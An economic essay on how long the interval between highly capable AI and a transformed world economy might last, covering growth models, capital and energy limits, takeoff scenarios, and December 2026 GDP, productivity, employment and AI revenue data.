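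Another assumption matters more over short intervals. Jones and Tonetti treat research as something society buys with ordinary output, so research and the rest of the economy become automated together. Their model can't describe an AI company that automates its own research years before anyone automates plumbing. The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years can. The evidence from Anthropic fits their model better, since AI research is already changing much faster than most industries.

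Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes their disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Both explanations seem partly right. If people agreed that AI would do 99% of all work by 2032, most would expect enormous growth whatever they thought about σ.

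Weak links may also delay AI's benefits more than its dangers, because a company has to fix every link to improve the chain, while an attacker only has to break one. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of AI that is superhuman at programming and little else. It would add modestly to GDP, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system. This is similar to Kokotajlo's objection that people could lose control of AI before it affects economic output.

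### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that doesn't come from extra workers and equipment. He multiplied the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving.

Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, or 4.6% of the economy. Early experiments with tools like ChatGPT suggested that AI would cut the cost of these tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. Acemoglu then lowered this estimate because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn and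 easy to check.

Each number was reasonable for the AI of 2023 but could now be too low. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to build a system for one narrow purpose. The estimated savings came from people using early chatbots, not agents that finish a day's work unaided. The method also leaves out new products and faster science, and it works only for small changes. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times as much.

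Even by the higher estimate, AI would raise output by only about 7% in ten years, so by the GDP test it wouldn't have a large impact until the late 2030s. But both estimates are for a decade in which AI helps with a limited set of tasks. Neither covers the case where AI could do nearly everything, so we can learn almost nothing from them about the length of the interval.

### Factories, power and experiments

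AI that could do every office job would still need robots, factories and power stations to transform the physical economy. Christiano's end stage would therefore require heavy investment. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy's capital (its buildings, machines and other equipment) is worth about 2.5 years of output, and that 5% of it wears out each year. If capital has to grow as fast as output, the annual growth rate is the share of output invested, divided by 2.5, minus 5%.

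| Share of output invested | Growth if capital is worth 2.5 years of output | Growth if capital is worth one year of output |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, about today's share | 3% | 15% |
| 50% | 15% | 45% |
| 100% | 35% | 95% |

With today's kind of capital, the economy couldn't grow by the 41% a year needed to double in two years, even if people stopped consuming and invested everything. The same equipment would have to produce much more. Some of this is possible, because many offices and factories stand empty at night and machines can run around the clock. Houses also make up a large part of the capital stock, and they wouldn't have to multiply along with the factories. A world with capital worth one year of output is therefore conceivable, but it would look very different from ours and take time to build.

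Energy supply is a more distant limit. People use roughly 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, so energy use could double about 13 times before it matched that amount. In the meantime, the tighter limit would be how quickly people or robots could build solar farms, power lines and chip factories.

AI companies are already finding that it takes time to turn money into equipment. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, but only $70 billion of that is due in the next 12 months. If AI's abilities began to improve much faster in 2027, much of this capacity would arrive too late to affect the first year.

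*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that human decisions wouldn't speed up with the technology. If progress sped up tenfold, it would feel to government officials as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

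### Years of technology in one year

GDP is slow to reflect these changes, because engineers can make a great deal of progress before factories use it. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests instead measuring progress in hard technology, such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robots and spacecraft. The unit is a year of progress at the average pace of the last 20 years. For example, if solar panels had been getting 10% cheaper every year, a 27% drop in price in one year would count as three years of progress.

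Cotra then imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and describes three views of what follows.

| View | Hard technology after 2028 | What this would mean for Christiano's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Little change for some months while AI improves itself, then centuries of progress within months, weeks or days | Probably months, with little economic warning |
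| Slow takeoff | Steadily faster progress as machines take over the physical side of making AI too, and a science-fiction world within years | Years, with visible signs before 2028 |
| No takeoff | Modestly faster progress, or just enough to keep up the old pace | The transformed world may never arrive |

Cotra thinks many people who aren't very worried about AI now expect AGI within a few years, as worried people do, but expect it to change the physical world slowly or hardly at all. The two groups used to argue about when AGI would come, and their agreement on timing hides how much they still disagree about its effects. The disagreement matters partly for military reasons. If a six-month lead in AI could put a country centuries ahead in weapons, the first country to build AGI could impose its will on all the others. The lead would matter much less if AGI changed the physical world slowly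 or hardly at all.

The views differ largely over how much of research is thinking. Suppose that developing a better battery is 60% thinking and 40% building and testing. If AI made the thinking instantaneous and changed nothing else, battery research would make 2.5 years of progress, at its current pace, every year. AI would have to cut research time by 90% to fit a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, and by 99% to fit it into a year.

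AI could do better than this by choosing more informative experiments, running many at once or replacing some with simulations. For the fast view to be right, these methods would have to save a huge amount of time in almost every field, including ones where nobody yet has the data for a good simulation. The view that little will change is also hard to defend, since even in the battery example progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra's slow takeoff looks the most plausible of the three for physical technology, though it still allows an interval of only a few years.

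### Whether the interval has begun

By December 2026, AI had clearly not met the first of Christiano's three tests for a large impact, a 10% gain in GDP. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But much of the extra growth came from building AI rather than using it. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the models it later runs turn out not to be useful.

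Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to what AI contributes. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947. Even if AI had caused the whole improvement on the previous cycle, including the years before ChatGPT existed, it would have raised output per hour by only about 5.5% in total.

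The second test is whether AI has automated a significant share of knowledge work. Employment figures show little sign of it. US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The number of jobs fell by 6,000, but job growth averaged 47,000 a month over the last three months. By most estimates, that is enough to keep unemployment steady when there is almost no net immigration.

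Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about one American worker in 800 over three and a half years. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 319,000 extra construction jobs at data centres. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that only about 1,200 of the layoffs came in October, though marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology are under visible pressure. The layoff count may be too high, because companies can blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or too low, because they can quietly stop hiring instead of laying people off.

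AI may also have already automated more work than the low number of layoffs suggests. In Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically waited for recessions to lay off workers whose jobs had been automated. If they do so again, AI's effect on employment could stay small for years and then appear within a few months, and people might mistake it for an ordinary downturn.

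AI revenue has grown far faster than anything in the official statistics. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August, 3.5 times the rate at the start of the year. Generative AI as a whole was earning nearly $200 billion a year, a little over a thousandth of world output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would equal today's world output in about six years. You and Bye call this extrapolation very naive, but it implies that either growth will slow sharply before then or AI will reshape the economy.

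Growth at the largest company, Anthropic, shows signs of slowing. Its annualized revenue was $65 billion at the end of July and about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that pace it would grow about 2.4-fold in a year, which is very fast for a company of its size but much slower than in early 2026, when its revenue more than tripled in one quarter.

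Revenue can greatly understate how much work AI does, because AI is cheap. Todd estimates that AI can do an hour-long coding task for $0.30 that would cost $30 if a person did it. If all $200 billion of AI revenue bought work at a hundredth of the human price, that work would be worth $20 trillion at human prices, or about a sixth of world output. The true figure must be far lower, since coding is an unusually favourable case and people use AI for many things they would never have paid anyone to do.

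The third test, whether transformative AI feels near, depends on whom one asks.

| Christiano's test | Evidence by December 2026 | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises GDP by 10% | US productivity growth since 2019 is close to its long-run average | No |
| AI automates a significant share of knowledge work | AI writes nearly all the code in many software teams, but US unemployment is 4.0% | In programming, perhaps, but not in most office work |
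| Transformative AI feels near | Christiano sees maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, while the median expert in a spring survey expected AGI in 2050 | For many people in the field, but not for most of the experts surveyed |

People can therefore disagree about whether the interval has begun even if they agree on every fact in the table. Only the GDP test is numerical, and even that will be hard to apply. Economists would have to estimate what output would have been without AI, and the GDP data they use can be revised. The first estimate of third-quarter US growth was 3.4%, almost a percentage point below the figure published a month later. If the interval lasts only months, it could end before economists agree that it has started.
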